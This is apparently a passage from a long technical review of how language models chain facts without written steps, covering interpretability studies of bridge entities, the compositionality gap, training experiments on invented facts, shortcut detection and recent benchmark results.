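| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 477 | 451 | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 397 | 168 | 41% |

Separating the incorrect cases from the missing ones matters because a wrong answer in the missing group may just mean the model lacks a fact, while in the incorrect group it can supply every fact when asked for it directly.

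In the correct group, Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which they could decode each entity. If the model solved the hops in order, the first bridge entity should appear at the subject's last token before the final answer appears at the end of the question. They call the reverse pattern layer-order inversion. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, where the last column covers only questions on which they could decode both entities:

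| Hops | First bridge entity, average layer | Final answer, average layer | Questions with the answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.8% |

On more than a third of individual two-hop questions, the answer was decodable before the bridge entity. Liu and colleagues report no such inversion on two-hop questions, but that is true only of the average. On average, the answer was decodable before the first bridge entity only on four-hop questions in Llama 3. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity came earlier on average at every length, even though inversions of this kind should be more common on longer questions.

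Some of these inversions may come from the reading method. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes can produce common names, such as countries, when applied to very early layers, and that these names can match an entity by coincidence. They repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of outputs least similar to the question. The inversion on four-hop questions remained, but the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.8 or 0.2, depending on how they applied the filter.

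The timing also gives reason for doubt. On four-hop questions, the answer appeared at layer 4.2 on average, about the same layer at which the subject's own name appeared at the subject token (4.4). The model is unlikely to have completed four lookups by then. It may instead be predicting a likely answer from the wording, since "English" is a good guess for a question about an official language even before the model has identified the country.

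Liu and colleagues propose a recall-and-extract account in which a model can reach the answer without first resolving the bridge entity. It extends the earlier idea that models retrieve many attributes of a subject and then extract the relevant one. In their account, early MLPs retrieve many possible entities at several tokens at once, including entities from later hops, and attention in deeper layers then selects among them. A bridge entity at one token can make the answer easier to recall at another. Liu and colleagues describe early recall of the answer at the end of the question as an "intuition-like signal" that can bias the final choice.

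In simplified form, their account adds up the contributions of several routes:

$$P(\text{answer}) \approx w_{\text{hops}} \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i + w_{\text{direct}}\, p_{\text{direct}} + \text{other routes}$$

The first term is the route through the bridge entities, and the second is direct recall of the answer. Each *w* is the weight of a route, and *pᵢ* is the chance of getting hop *i* right. If every hop has a 90% chance of success, the first route works 81% of the time with two hops but only 66% with four, so direct recall would matter relatively more in longer chains. The equation is a way of organizing the idea, and the experiments don't measure the weights.

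To test whether the early signal affects the answer, Liu and colleagues ran each prompt normally but replaced one internal activation with its value from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, replacing an early-layer activation at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing one at the subject, especially on longer questions. In Llama 3, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject.

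No single model both clearly inverts the order predicted by the sequential account and depends strongly on the early signal. In Llama 3, the answer appears before the first bridge entity on average, but early states at the end of the question have little effect on the output. In GPT-J, those states have a large effect, but the average order matches the sequential account. The results are good reason to reject a strict rule that every hop must finish before the next begins, but stronger models may still rely mostly on a sequential route.

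Some of Biran and colleagues' figures suggest a looser account, in which the final token doesn't need to contain a readable "John Lennon" before it can produce "Yoko Ono". The researchers could decode the bridge entity at the final token in only 34% to 75% of correct cases. In three of the six models, the bridge entity first appeared there later, on average, than the answer did, although the averages cover different sets of questions.

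Training may also affect the order. Massoli and colleagues studied small looped transformers that other researchers had trained on chains of invented facts. Entities became decodable in the order of the chain, even with 12 hops. In one model, they replaced the part of a hidden state that identified the current bridge entity with the same part from another chain. On ten-hop questions, the final answer then followed the other chain in 79% to 97% of cases, from the second pass through the layers onward. When the replacement came from a chain that had reached the same entity by a different relation, the model still gave the original answer in more than 99% of cases. This is unusually clear evidence of sequential reasoning, but these models were trained on exactly this task, unlike models trained on ordinary text.

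The two accounts also explain failures differently. Biran and colleagues emphasize that the bridge entity arrives too late, after the layers that could use it. In their incorrect group, Liu and colleagues found that entities from later hops were harder to decode in early layers, especially at the end of the question, and that in deep layers the right answer often failed to stand out from the bridge entities. They think the model recalled too little of the relevant knowledge in this context, or attention failed to select it, and that back-patching works by strengthening this early recall. Repair rates alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because sending a later state back through the early layers should help under both.

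### What a decodable bridge entity shows

Finding "Texas" at the end of "the state containing Dallas" is good evidence that the model has connected the two, as long as the reading method did not add the connection itself. It doesn't reliably indicate whether the model will use the connection. Biran and colleagues found the bridge entity in 46% of the cases that Llama 3 8B answered correctly and in 46% of those it got wrong.

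A decodable bridge entity can also be wrong. Biran and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, looked for the correct bridge entity in questions whose first hop the model could answer correctly. Their results describe known bridging facts, but invented ones might behave the same way. For example, a guess that the invented town of Velmora is in California could also form at the end of the phrase and travel to the final token. Lindsey and colleagues' swap created a similar situation, because the later layers found California's capital even though Dallas is not in California. Such an intervention can confirm that an answer depends on a bridge entity without showing whether the bridging fact was right.

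Across many questions, failure to find the bridge entity is associated with a lack of knowledge. Liu and colleagues decoded early bridge entities at the subject token much less often in the missing group than in the other two. But this failure is weak evidence for any single question, because Biran and colleagues failed to find the bridge entity at the end of the phrase in 25% to 54% of cases where a model answered both the first hop and the full question correctly.

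If the reading method fails to find the bridge entity, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't know the bridging fact. Suppose a model knows 80% of the bridging facts in a set, and the method finds the correct entity for 46% of the known facts, the rate in Llama 3 8B, and for 5% of the unknown ones, through lucky guesses. If the method finds the entity, the chance that the model knows the fact rises from 80% to about 97%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to about 69%.

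A bridge entity may be present but hard to find because it is at a different token or readable for only a few layers. Biran and colleagues could often decode it from early layers where it was not among the top tokens in the logit lens. The model may also have reached the right answer without using the bridge entity.

The result also depends on how the stored facts are read. Massoli and colleagues read them from eight of their looped models after the first pass through the layers. The models' own output layers did worse than a uniform guess. Trained readers given the same hidden states did better, beating a uniform guess by 5.3 bits in the best case. Massoli and colleagues caution that even a trained reader can fail to detect information stored in some forms.

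The right layer to check may depend on how much else the model has learned. With facts about 20,000 invented people, the eight-pass models made nearly all the readable information available about halfway through. With 100,000 people, they took 84% of the passes to do this, although the final amount was almost the same. Someone who checked only the halfway point would have underestimated how much information the second group of models eventually made available.

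Searching every layer and several tokens reduces the risk of missing a bridge entity but increases the chance of finding the right name by accident. A researcher looking for "Texas" should therefore run the same search for "Ohio" and count how often it appears.

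## Why chaining fails when both facts are known

A model may know that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, yet name the wrong capital for the state containing Dallas. In 2022, Press and colleagues called this failure the compositionality gap. They had found that GPT-3 models often got two-hop questions wrong even when they could answer both parts separately. The gap is the share of failures among questions whose parts the model knows:

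$$\text{gap} = \frac{N(\text{both hops right, two-hop answer wrong})}{N(\text{both hops right})}$$

By Liu and colleagues' counts, Llama 3 8B has a gap of 41% on two-hop questions. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap on four tasks, two of them factual, in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* It fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model they tested to 39% in the largest, but did not shrink between the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models. Reasoning before answering made more difference. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation.

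With a gap this large, a wrong two-hop answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the bridging fact. Suppose a model knows 80% of the bridging facts in a set and all of the second-hop facts. It answers wrongly 41% of the time when it knows both facts (the gap) and 95% of the time when it lacks the bridging fact. After a wrong answer, there is still a 63% chance that the model knows the bridging fact.

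### Storing a fact twice

To find out why chaining fails, researchers have trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts, which lets them control exactly what the training data contains. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, generated 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random relations to other entities. They trained an 8-layer model on all 40,000 facts individually and on two-hop chains, where the model has to predict the final entity from a starting entity and two relations. The training chains used only 95% of the facts, called chained facts here. The other 5% are called isolated facts because they appeared in training only on their own.

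After about 14,000 training steps, the model was over 99% accurate on its training data but at most 9.2% accurate on new chains of chained facts. When training continued for about 50 times as long, accuracy on these new chains became nearly perfect. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. The model was still failing on chains of isolated facts after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues found, using the logit lens and activation patching, that the trained model looked up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. The upper layers can't use facts stored in the lower layers' weights, so a fact must also be stored in the upper layers to serve as a second hop. Training doesn't encourage the model to store that second copy for an isolated fact.

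This also suggests why the model eventually stops memorising. In the main experiment, it had 40,000 facts and 273,600 chains to learn. Memorising everything means storing 313,600 items, while keeping two copies of every fact takes at most 80,000. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which favours the solution that stores fewer items. Consistent with this, a higher ratio of chains to facts made the model generalise sooner, but adding entities at the same ratio did not.

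Wang and colleagues confirmed that the correct bridge entity was present at layer 5 even on chains of isolated facts, which the model got wrong. The model did generalise to isolated facts when it could look up both at once. When comparing two entities' ages, for example, it found both ages in its lower layers.

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) supports the idea of two copies with a different method, estimating how much information models of various sizes could store. The results suggested that a model must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but only once if it writes out the intermediate step.

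### Why the second hop fails

Wang and colleagues tested either two chained facts or two isolated ones, so they could not tell which hop caused the failure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an 8-layer model on the same kind of data and also tested chains that mixed chained and isolated facts. The table's last column gives results for a repaired model that uses its layers twice.

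| First hop | Second hop | Standard model | Model that reuses its layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chained fact | Chained fact | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated fact | Chained fact | over 80% | 97% |
| Chained fact | Isolated fact | about 0% | 97% |
| Isolated fact | Isolated fact | about 0% | 84% |

The standard model could use an isolated fact as the first hop but not as the second. If "Dallas is in Texas" were isolated and "the capital of Texas is Austin" were chained, it would usually answer correctly. If the capital fact were isolated and the Dallas fact chained, it would almost always fail, although it could state both facts.

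A model cannot always use a first hop that it learned in isolation. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), the source of these mixed tests, found that the model succeeded only when its training included chained facts that lead to the same bridge entity. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, models answering directly failed whenever the training chains systematically left out part of either hop.

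Zhang and colleagues used a patching test to see what makes the first hop succeed. In terms of the Dallas example, it works like this:

1. Take a chain that the model has learned, such as the one from Dallas through Texas to Austin.
2. Find the hidden state at layer 5 where the model has worked out "Texas".
3. Replace it with the corresponding state from another single fact that leads to Texas, such as the state containing Houston.
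4. Check whether the model still answers "Austin".

Early in training, the replacement usually broke the answer, so the model was representing the same entity differently depending on how it had reached it. Replacements from chained facts began to work at about the time the model began to solve new chains of such facts. Replacements from isolated facts began to work later, as the model became more accurate on chains whose first hop was an isolated fact. The first hop therefore seems to succeed once different routes to an entity produce interchangeable states, though the evidence is mainly that the timing matches.

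For the second hop, Zhang and colleagues tested how much work the upper layers do. At the token for the relation (the second one, in a chain), they fitted a linear map from the hidden state at layer *ℓ* to the state at the final layer *L*:

$$h^{L} \approx W h^{\ell}$$

For single facts, a linear map from layer 5 predicted the final state almost perfectly. The lower layers had already retrieved the answer, and the upper layers only converted it into an output. For two-hop chains, the fit at layer 5 was much worse, because the upper layers still had to combine the bridge entity with the second relation.

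Attention blocking gave the same result. Blocking attention from the relation to the subject in the lower layers badly impaired recall of a single fact, but blocking it in layers 6 to 8 had little effect. For chains, blocking attention from the second relation to the position holding the bridge entity had almost no effect in the lower layers, but reduced accuracy to nearly zero in layers 6 to 8. Training on a single fact therefore teaches the upper layers to output its answer rather than look it up from a hidden state.

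If this is right, training the upper layers to look up isolated facts should fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained layers 6 to 8 on isolated facts, using hidden states for the entity and relation instead of words. Accuracy rose substantially on both kinds of chain that had failed, although the model had seen no two-hop examples containing those facts. This is stronger evidence than the linear fit because the training changed the suspected cause and the failure largely went away.

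A second repair used the same weights for the top four layers as for the bottom four, much like the looped models that Massoli and colleagues studied. The second hop could then use the same stored facts as the first. Sharing weights also made the bridge entity's state at layer 5 more like its state at layer 1 when the model read the entity directly as input. The cosine similarity between the two rose from about 0 to 0.81.

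The size of the improvement is uncertain for chains of two isolated facts, because the figure is 84% in the main results but about 60% in an appendix. With real facts from Wikidata, the repaired GPT-style model reached 79% when only the second hop was isolated and 66% when both were. These facts came from a dense network around 100 well-connected people, because ordinary datasets have too few chains per fact for this kind of learning.

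### Teaching fictional facts to large models

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested chaining in models already trained on ordinary text, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o. They invented 693 pairs of facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. Because the people are fictional, a model can't have picked up a shortcut from its earlier training.

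The researchers fine-tuned the models on all the facts, each reworded 30 times. For 450 pairs, the training data also included two-hop questions with answers, so that the models could learn to chain facts. The researchers then tested the models on the other 243 pairs, whose facts the models had seen only separately. The models answered questions about single facts almost perfectly and did well on two-hop questions when they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer without writing out that step, their accuracy was no better than chance.

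When Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct failed to name the right city, they gave it about as low a probability as they gave cities taken at random from other questions, so there was no sign of partial progress towards the answer. Only these two models allowed this check.

Chaining succeeded at least some of the time in two easier settings:

- **Both facts in one training document.** This is not clear evidence of chaining, since a model that sees Russ and Showing together can learn to connect them directly, without using Hay.
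- **Both facts in the prompt.** Here the model can read the facts through attention and does not have to retrieve them from its weights.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) gives some theoretical support for the difference between separate and joint training. It proves that a simplified model that learns A → B and B → C separately can't then go directly from A to C, but notes that the model may learn to do so if both steps appear in one training sequence.

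In 2024, Balesni and colleagues concluded that language models lack a general ability to chain facts without writing the steps. They also cited nine leading models of the time, which did poorly on real facts. They dropped the general claim in a 2025 revision, after an experiment that paired fictional facts with real ones. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B Instruct that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language or when it was released. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the questions that combined them without writing the steps.

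The revised conclusion is that models can chain separately learned facts, but not reliably. Some of the 20% may be luck, because in Shi's similar test, Llama 3 8B scored 8% before learning the fictional facts and 17% after fine-tuning.

These results fit Zhang and colleagues' table reasonably well. A chain of two fictional facts resembles a chain of two isolated facts, which fails. A fictional fact followed by a real one resembles an isolated fact followed by a chained one, if the real fact served as a second hop in the original training data. But 20% is far below the 80% that the small model reached on such chains, so something else must also limit large models.

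### A word to say and an entity to read

Shi thinks chaining fails because of the form in which fine-tuning stores a new fact. Suppose researchers teach a model that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. Fine-tuning trains it to output the word "Latvia" after a sentence about her citizenship. But the second hop, finding the official language of her country, works only if the hidden state at the end of "the country where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship" resembles the state the model has when it reads "Latvia" in a text.

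To find out where the second hop reads the bridge entity, Shi took two-hop questions and models that had not been fine-tuned on new facts. At the last token of the phrase describing the bridge entity, Shi replaced the hidden state at one layer with the state from "This is about Latvia", or whatever the entity was. Here are the results, as the share of questions answered correctly:

| Model | Best layers for insertion | No insertion | Best result with insertion | Entity named in the question |
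|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2–10 | 6% | 20% | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0–10 | 3% | 26% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6–12 | 4% | 20% | 22% |

Insertion in these layers gave 60% to 90% of the accuracy of naming the entity in the question, but it stopped helping in late layers. All the scores are low partly because Shi did not check whether the models knew the second-hop facts, and because Shi accepted only short completions of one form.

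The second hop starts reading the bridge entity by these early or middle layers but continues much longer. In Shi's attention-blocking test, it finishes at layer 24 in Qwen2.5-7B, 18 in Llama 3 8B and 26 in Qwen3-8B. So a bridge entity that is clear at layer 8 but fades by layer 15 might still be of little use.

Shi then measured how fine-tuning changed the model's state at the bridge phrase, using questions about real people and things with altered facts. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and only 38% after. The model could state the new fact, but in most cases the second hop still used a state closer to the old entity.

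In Shi's patching test on Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the state at the bridge phrase restored many of the answers, raising accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55%. The same replacement brought Llama 3 8B to 35–45% and Qwen3-8B to 45–51%.

In 25% to 56% of errors, the model named the bridge entity instead of the final answer. Asked for the official language of Lipnitskaya's country, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B answered "Latvia". In other cases, the model used the old fact. After learning that gelato comes from Portugal, it still gave Rome as the capital of gelato's country of origin.

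If the question asks for a language, "Latvia" is a wrong answer, but it is evidence that the model has linked the person to that country. "Rome" suggests that the model used Italy as its bridge entity. Neither answer shows whether the underlying fact is true, since a model could give the same answer after guessing the bridge entity.

### Training the bridge directly

Shi also trained models to store new facts in the form that the second hop reads. The method, called Legible, adds a term to the usual training objective that penalises the distance between two hidden states:

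$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d) - e_t(o) \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o) \rVert^2}$$

Here *h* is the model's state at the end of a description *d*, such as "Lipnitskaya's country of citizenship", and *e* is the original model's state at the name of the new entity *o*. Both states come from layer *t*, where the second hop finishes reading. Another term keeps the states for other people's countries from changing. The training data contains no two-hop questions.

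This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on two-hop questions about new facts from 30% to 71%. The original model scored 54% on the same chains with its own facts. On the test that pairs fictional people with real entities, Legible raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17% to 49%. The model answered 67% of the second-hop questions correctly when they named the entity.

Shi's most informative comparison changes only the state that the bridge should match. When the target was the vector that makes the model output the right word, accuracy was 22–23% across the three models. When the target was the state from reading that word, accuracy was 62–71%. The new fact is the same in both cases, so the form in which the model stores it matters a great deal.

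Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, reached a similar diagnosis. They found that moving hidden states between layers fixed many failures after fine-tuning, and suggested that facts can be present in the model without reaching the layers that could use them. Their remedy trains middle layers to resemble later ones. In Shi's tests, it scored 23% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 30% for ordinary fine-tuning. Shi's account predicts this, because later layers hold the fact in the form needed for output.

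Theory also supports the need for a common form. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proved that a simplified model can chain A → B and B → C if its training also includes examples that map each bridge entity to itself, such as "Texas → Texas". Without these examples, the first hop produces a state unrelated to the one the second hop needs, so chaining fails.

However, a repaired model may give right answers without reasoning in two steps. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes related experiments in which the researchers attributed the benefit of such examples to a direct link from the subject to the answer. Shi's replacements are better evidence on this point. They show that the repaired models' answers do depend on the bridge, because putting the old entity back into it lowered accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%.

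### Facts learned in pretraining

Shi tested a different situation from Zhang and colleagues, which is why they seem to disagree about which hop is at fault. In most of Shi's questions, the bridging fact is new and the second fact comes from pretraining (the original training on large amounts of text), so a usable bridge entity is often enough. In Zhang and colleagues' failing chains, the upper layers have never learned to look up the second fact, so a good bridge entity does not help.

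Shi's results for AlphaEdit suggest that large models have the second problem too. AlphaEdit inserts a fact into the early MLP layers, where the subject's name triggers it. The three models answered 30% to 58% of questions correctly when only the first hop needed the new fact, but 6% to 12% when only the second hop did. We would expect this gap if a model can no longer use a fact stored in early layers by the time it has found the bridge entity.

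Ordinary fine-tuning appears to avoid this, with 81% to 89% accuracy when the new fact comes last. But the fine-tuned models may have been overusing the word they had just learned to output, which is the answer to those questions. They also got most questions about other subjects of the same relation wrong, including many they had answered correctly before.

Models can also fail to chain facts they learned in pretraining. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 chains of well-known facts, such as from the *Mona Lisa* through Leonardo to Italy. The models knew at least 19 of the first hops and all of the second hops, but solved only 11 or 12 of the chains. When they failed, they typically named the bridge entity, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. This error is therefore not just a side effect of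 fine-tuning.

Shi examined 1,302 facts about who wrote a work, all known to Qwen2.5-7B. At the end of "was written by", the logit lens ranked the author among the top ten tokens for 78% of works. At the end of "the person who wrote [work]", it did so for at most 0.1% in any layer from 8 to 26. The author may still have been present, because the logit lens detects only words in the form the model uses for output. If Shi is right that the second hop reads a different form, the lens could miss a usable bridge entity.

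Interventions give better evidence. Replacing the bridge state with the state the model produces when it processes the author's name raised two-hop accuracy from 27% to 39% on 758 questions. The bridge state therefore caused some of the failures, but most of the wrong answers remained after the replacement.

In another test, Shi used Legible to retrain Qwen2.5-7B on bridging facts it already knew, then asked two-hop questions whose second hops the training had not covered. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89% on 203 questions whose parts the model could answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered accuracy to 57%, so extra exposure to the facts does not explain the gain. The original model had got 50 of the questions wrong, though not because it lacked the bridging facts, and Legible corrected about three quarters of them.

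The repair worked only for the facts that Shi rewrote. Retraining the model on 120 facts of one relation hardly changed its accuracy on chains using other facts of that relation (54% before and 56% after). The model had apparently not learned a general way to make bridge entities usable.

A language model can learn facts in pretraining and still fail to chain them. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models from scratch on English biographies of 100,000 invented people. Some of these people also appeared in two-hop statements, such as one giving the birthday of a person's friend. For people who did not, the models answered single-hop questions with up to 97% accuracy but two-hop questions with only 1% to 2%.

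For people who did appear in two-hop statements, accuracy reached 76% when some of those statements left out the friend's name, but was about 2% when all of them included it. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a general method of chaining. If so, the models may not have used the bridge entity even when they answered correctly.

Models trained on ordinary text do better than this, possibly for two reasons. Their training data may mention the same entity in many roles, sometimes as the answer and sometimes as the subject, and so train the upper layers on it. Related facts may also appear together often enough for the model to learn direct links. Karmim and colleagues do not settle whether such natural co-occurrence can replace explicit two-hop examples.

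Back-patching can't separate these explanations, because it could help whether the model finds the bridge entity too late, lacks a second copy of a fact or has the bridge state in the wrong form. Inserting a clean reading of the right entity is a more specific test, but it supplies the bridging fact, so it can't show whether the model already knew that fact.

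## Right answers that never used the bridging fact

The direct links that Karmim and colleagues suspected would be one kind of shortcut. A shortcut skips the bridge entity, so a model that uses one can answer correctly without having learned the bridging fact.

### Ways around the bridge entity

The simplest shortcut relies on things being mentioned together in the training text. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Yang and colleagues who studied the singer of "Superstition", give an example in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*. They ask for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. A model could go from the tower to France and from France to Paris. But the tower is in Paris, and many texts mention the two together, so the model could answer correctly without retrieving France.

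A model can also guess from the relation alone. Suppose the question is in which country the maker of Beats headphones is headquartered. Many well-known electronics companies are American, so a model that ignored the word "Beats" could still answer "United States".

Sometimes a model can guess the answer from the subject's name. The company that owns *The Seattle Times* is based in Seattle, and a model can give that answer without having learned anything about the company. A model can also guess the bridge entity from a name. Asked for the capital of the country where an obscure footballer with a Japanese name was born, it may guess Japan and correctly answer Tokyo. It then uses the bridge entity without ever having learned the bridging fact. An observer who decoded "Japan" from the hidden states could easily mistake the guess for a recalled fact.

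Even a false bridging fact can lead to a right answer, because different bridge entities often share an attribute. For example, a model that wrongly placed Machu Picchu in Ecuador instead of Peru would still correctly answer "Spanish" when asked for the main language of the country that contains it. When Yang and colleagues decoded a model's hidden state at the name "Machu Picchu", the top tokens included "Peru" but also "cuador", apparently a piece of "Ecuador".

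Deleting parts of the question reveals some of these routes. If the model still answers "United States" without the word "Beats", it can guess from the relation alone. If it still answers "Paris" when the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower but no country, it can go straight from the tower to the city. Neither deletion would reveal the mistake about Ecuador.

### Measuring chaining without shortcuts

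*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* introduced SOCRATES ("shortcut-free latent reasoning"), a dataset designed to block these routes as far as possible. The researchers selected its relations and facts for this purpose and excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text, such as the one about the Eiffel Tower. They also removed cases where a model might have guessed a common answer or exploited a partial match. Most developers don't publish their training data, so the check for co-occurrence can reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

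On the remaining questions, the researchers measured latent composability, the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly without written steps when it knows both facts. This equals one minus the compositionality gap.

The best models reached 80% when the bridge entity was a country but only 5% when it was a year. The bridge entity is a year in the question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The measure counts only questions whose parts the model can answer, so missing facts can't explain the difference.

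One possible reason is that the upper layers need training to look up an entity's attributes, as they did in the experiments on invented facts. Ordinary text often mentions a country indirectly and then discusses its capital, language or government. Passages that mention a year indirectly and then describe something that happened in it are probably much rarer.

If models can almost never recall a year and then use it to find another fact, a model that correctly names the Olympic host probably got the answer another way.

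### What a shortcut looks like inside the model

To look for internal differences between the two routes, Yang and colleagues sorted two-hop questions into two groups, separately for each of eight open models with up to 32 billion parameters. A question went into the shortcut group if the model could still produce the answer after they masked parts of the prompt. It went into the latent-reasoning group if it had only one possible answer, the model showed no shortcut on it, and the model named the right bridge entity when asked to write out its steps.

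The shortcut group was about four to seven times as large as the latent-reasoning group in every model. For Llama 2 7B, the shortcut group had 1,878 questions and the latent-reasoning group had 328. Another 2,522 questions, more than half of the total, fitted neither definition.

Attention blocking did not separate the groups well. Preventing the final token from reading the subject lowered the probability of the answer by at most 40% to 50% in both groups, although the effect came slightly earlier for shortcuts. This makes sense, since a model needs to read "Eiffel Tower" whether it retrieves France first or retrieves Paris directly.

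The content of the subject's hidden state was more informative. Yang and colleagues measured it with an attribute rate, adapted from Geva and colleagues' work on enrichment. This is the share of the top 1,000 logit-lens tokens at the end of the subject's name that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about a given entity. These were the average rates for the subject, the bridge entity and the answer:

| Model | Group | Subject | Bridge entity | Answer |
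|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Latent reasoning | 53% | 58% | 38% |
| Llama 2 7B | Shortcut | 48% | 5% | 35% |
| Llama 2 13B | Latent reasoning | 54% | 61% | 40% |
| Llama 2 13B | Shortcut | 52% | 8% | 38% |

Words related to the answer were about equally common in both groups, so finding "Paris" at "Eiffel Tower" would not reveal how the model reached the answer. Words related to the bridge entity were common only in the latent-reasoning group. In that group, the bridge entity itself was most prominent in the middle layers and then faded, so someone who read only the upper layers might miss it.

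The researchers turned this difference into a classifier called the Attribute Rate Ratio:

$$\text{ARR} = \log\left(\frac{\text{AR}(\text{bridge entity})}{\text{AR}(\text{answer})}\right)$$

AR is the attribute rate over a few layers around the point where it levels off. A ratio above zero counts as latent reasoning, and any other ratio counts as a shortcut. The average rates for Llama 2 7B give a ratio of log(58/38) ≈ 0.42 for latent reasoning and log(5/35) ≈ −1.95 for shortcuts.

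Across the eight models, the classifier correctly identified 89% to 92% of the shortcut questions and 86% to 89% of the latent-reasoning ones. But a positive ratio is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because shortcuts are much more common. In Llama 2 7B, the classifier would correctly flag about 288 questions as latent reasoning and wrongly flag about 182 shortcuts, so only 61% of the flagged questions would belong to the latent-reasoning group.

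The labels are also uncertain, because a model that names France when it writes out its steps may not use France when it answers directly. Since nobody knows the true route, the classifier's accuracy measures only agreement with the masking and written-step tests. Computing the ratio requires knowing the correct bridge entity and answer in advance. If the correct bridge entity is Peru, the ratio could show that the model retrieved Peru, but it could not by itself identify Ecuador as the entity the model retrieved instead.

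To check whether the model uses the bridge information, Yang and colleagues reduced the scores of bridge-related words and converted the edited scores back into a hidden state. This made the right answer less likely on latent-reasoning questions, with a smaller effect in the 13-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. The result supports the idea that the bridge entity matters for these questions, but they report the test only for this group, so it doesn't show that shortcut answers would persist after the same edit.

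In another experiment, they fine-tuned the models on text that mentioned each subject together with the answer. For latent-reasoning questions, the bridge entity's attribute rate fell from 58% to 27% in the smaller model and from 61% to 24% in the larger one, while the answer's rate hardly changed. Further training can therefore weaken the bridge entity's signal for the same question, so the question alone does not determine the route. But 27% is still well above the 5% typical of shortcuts, so the training may have added a direct route without fully replacing the old one.

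Shortcuts may also make a model harder to mislead. Yang and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a false bridging fact to the prompt. For example, they stated that William W. Blair was born in Beijing, then asked which county his birthplace is in. The ratio indicated a shortcut in 77% to 79% of cases where the Llama 2 models kept their right answer, compared with 42% to 54% of cases where they switched to a wrong one. A false claim about the birthplace should not affect a model that answers without using the birthplace. But a model with a firm memory of the true birthplace might also ignore the claim, so resistance alone does not prove a shortcut.

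### How well newer models chain facts

Many of the models in these studies are small or old, and the best models have become much better at chaining facts without written steps. The clearest measurements of this ability use questions that combine unrelated facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Few texts would mention Tesla and that element together. On one set of such questions, always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, and the intermediate values are equally hard to guess. A wrong country can still lead to the right language, but a wrong age can't lead to the right element because each atomic number belongs to only one element.

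These are the best results for three models that had to answer immediately:

| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models tested were at or near chance on four-hop questions.

Filler tokens, the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question, raised the scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. The filler contains no information about the answer, but it gives the model more token positions at which to compute, though no more layers in an ordinary transformer. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop ones, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%.

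The Gemini scores may be inflated because the model could have reasoned without the interface reporting it. Google provides no setting that turns off the model's reasoning, so the tester started the model's reply for it and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. The tester put the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%. Gemini's poor results on four-hop questions support that estimate, since hidden reasoning should have helped there too.

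Missing knowledge explains few of the failures, at least in Claude Opus 4.5. It answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Without written steps, it did worse on two-hop questions than Opus 4 did.

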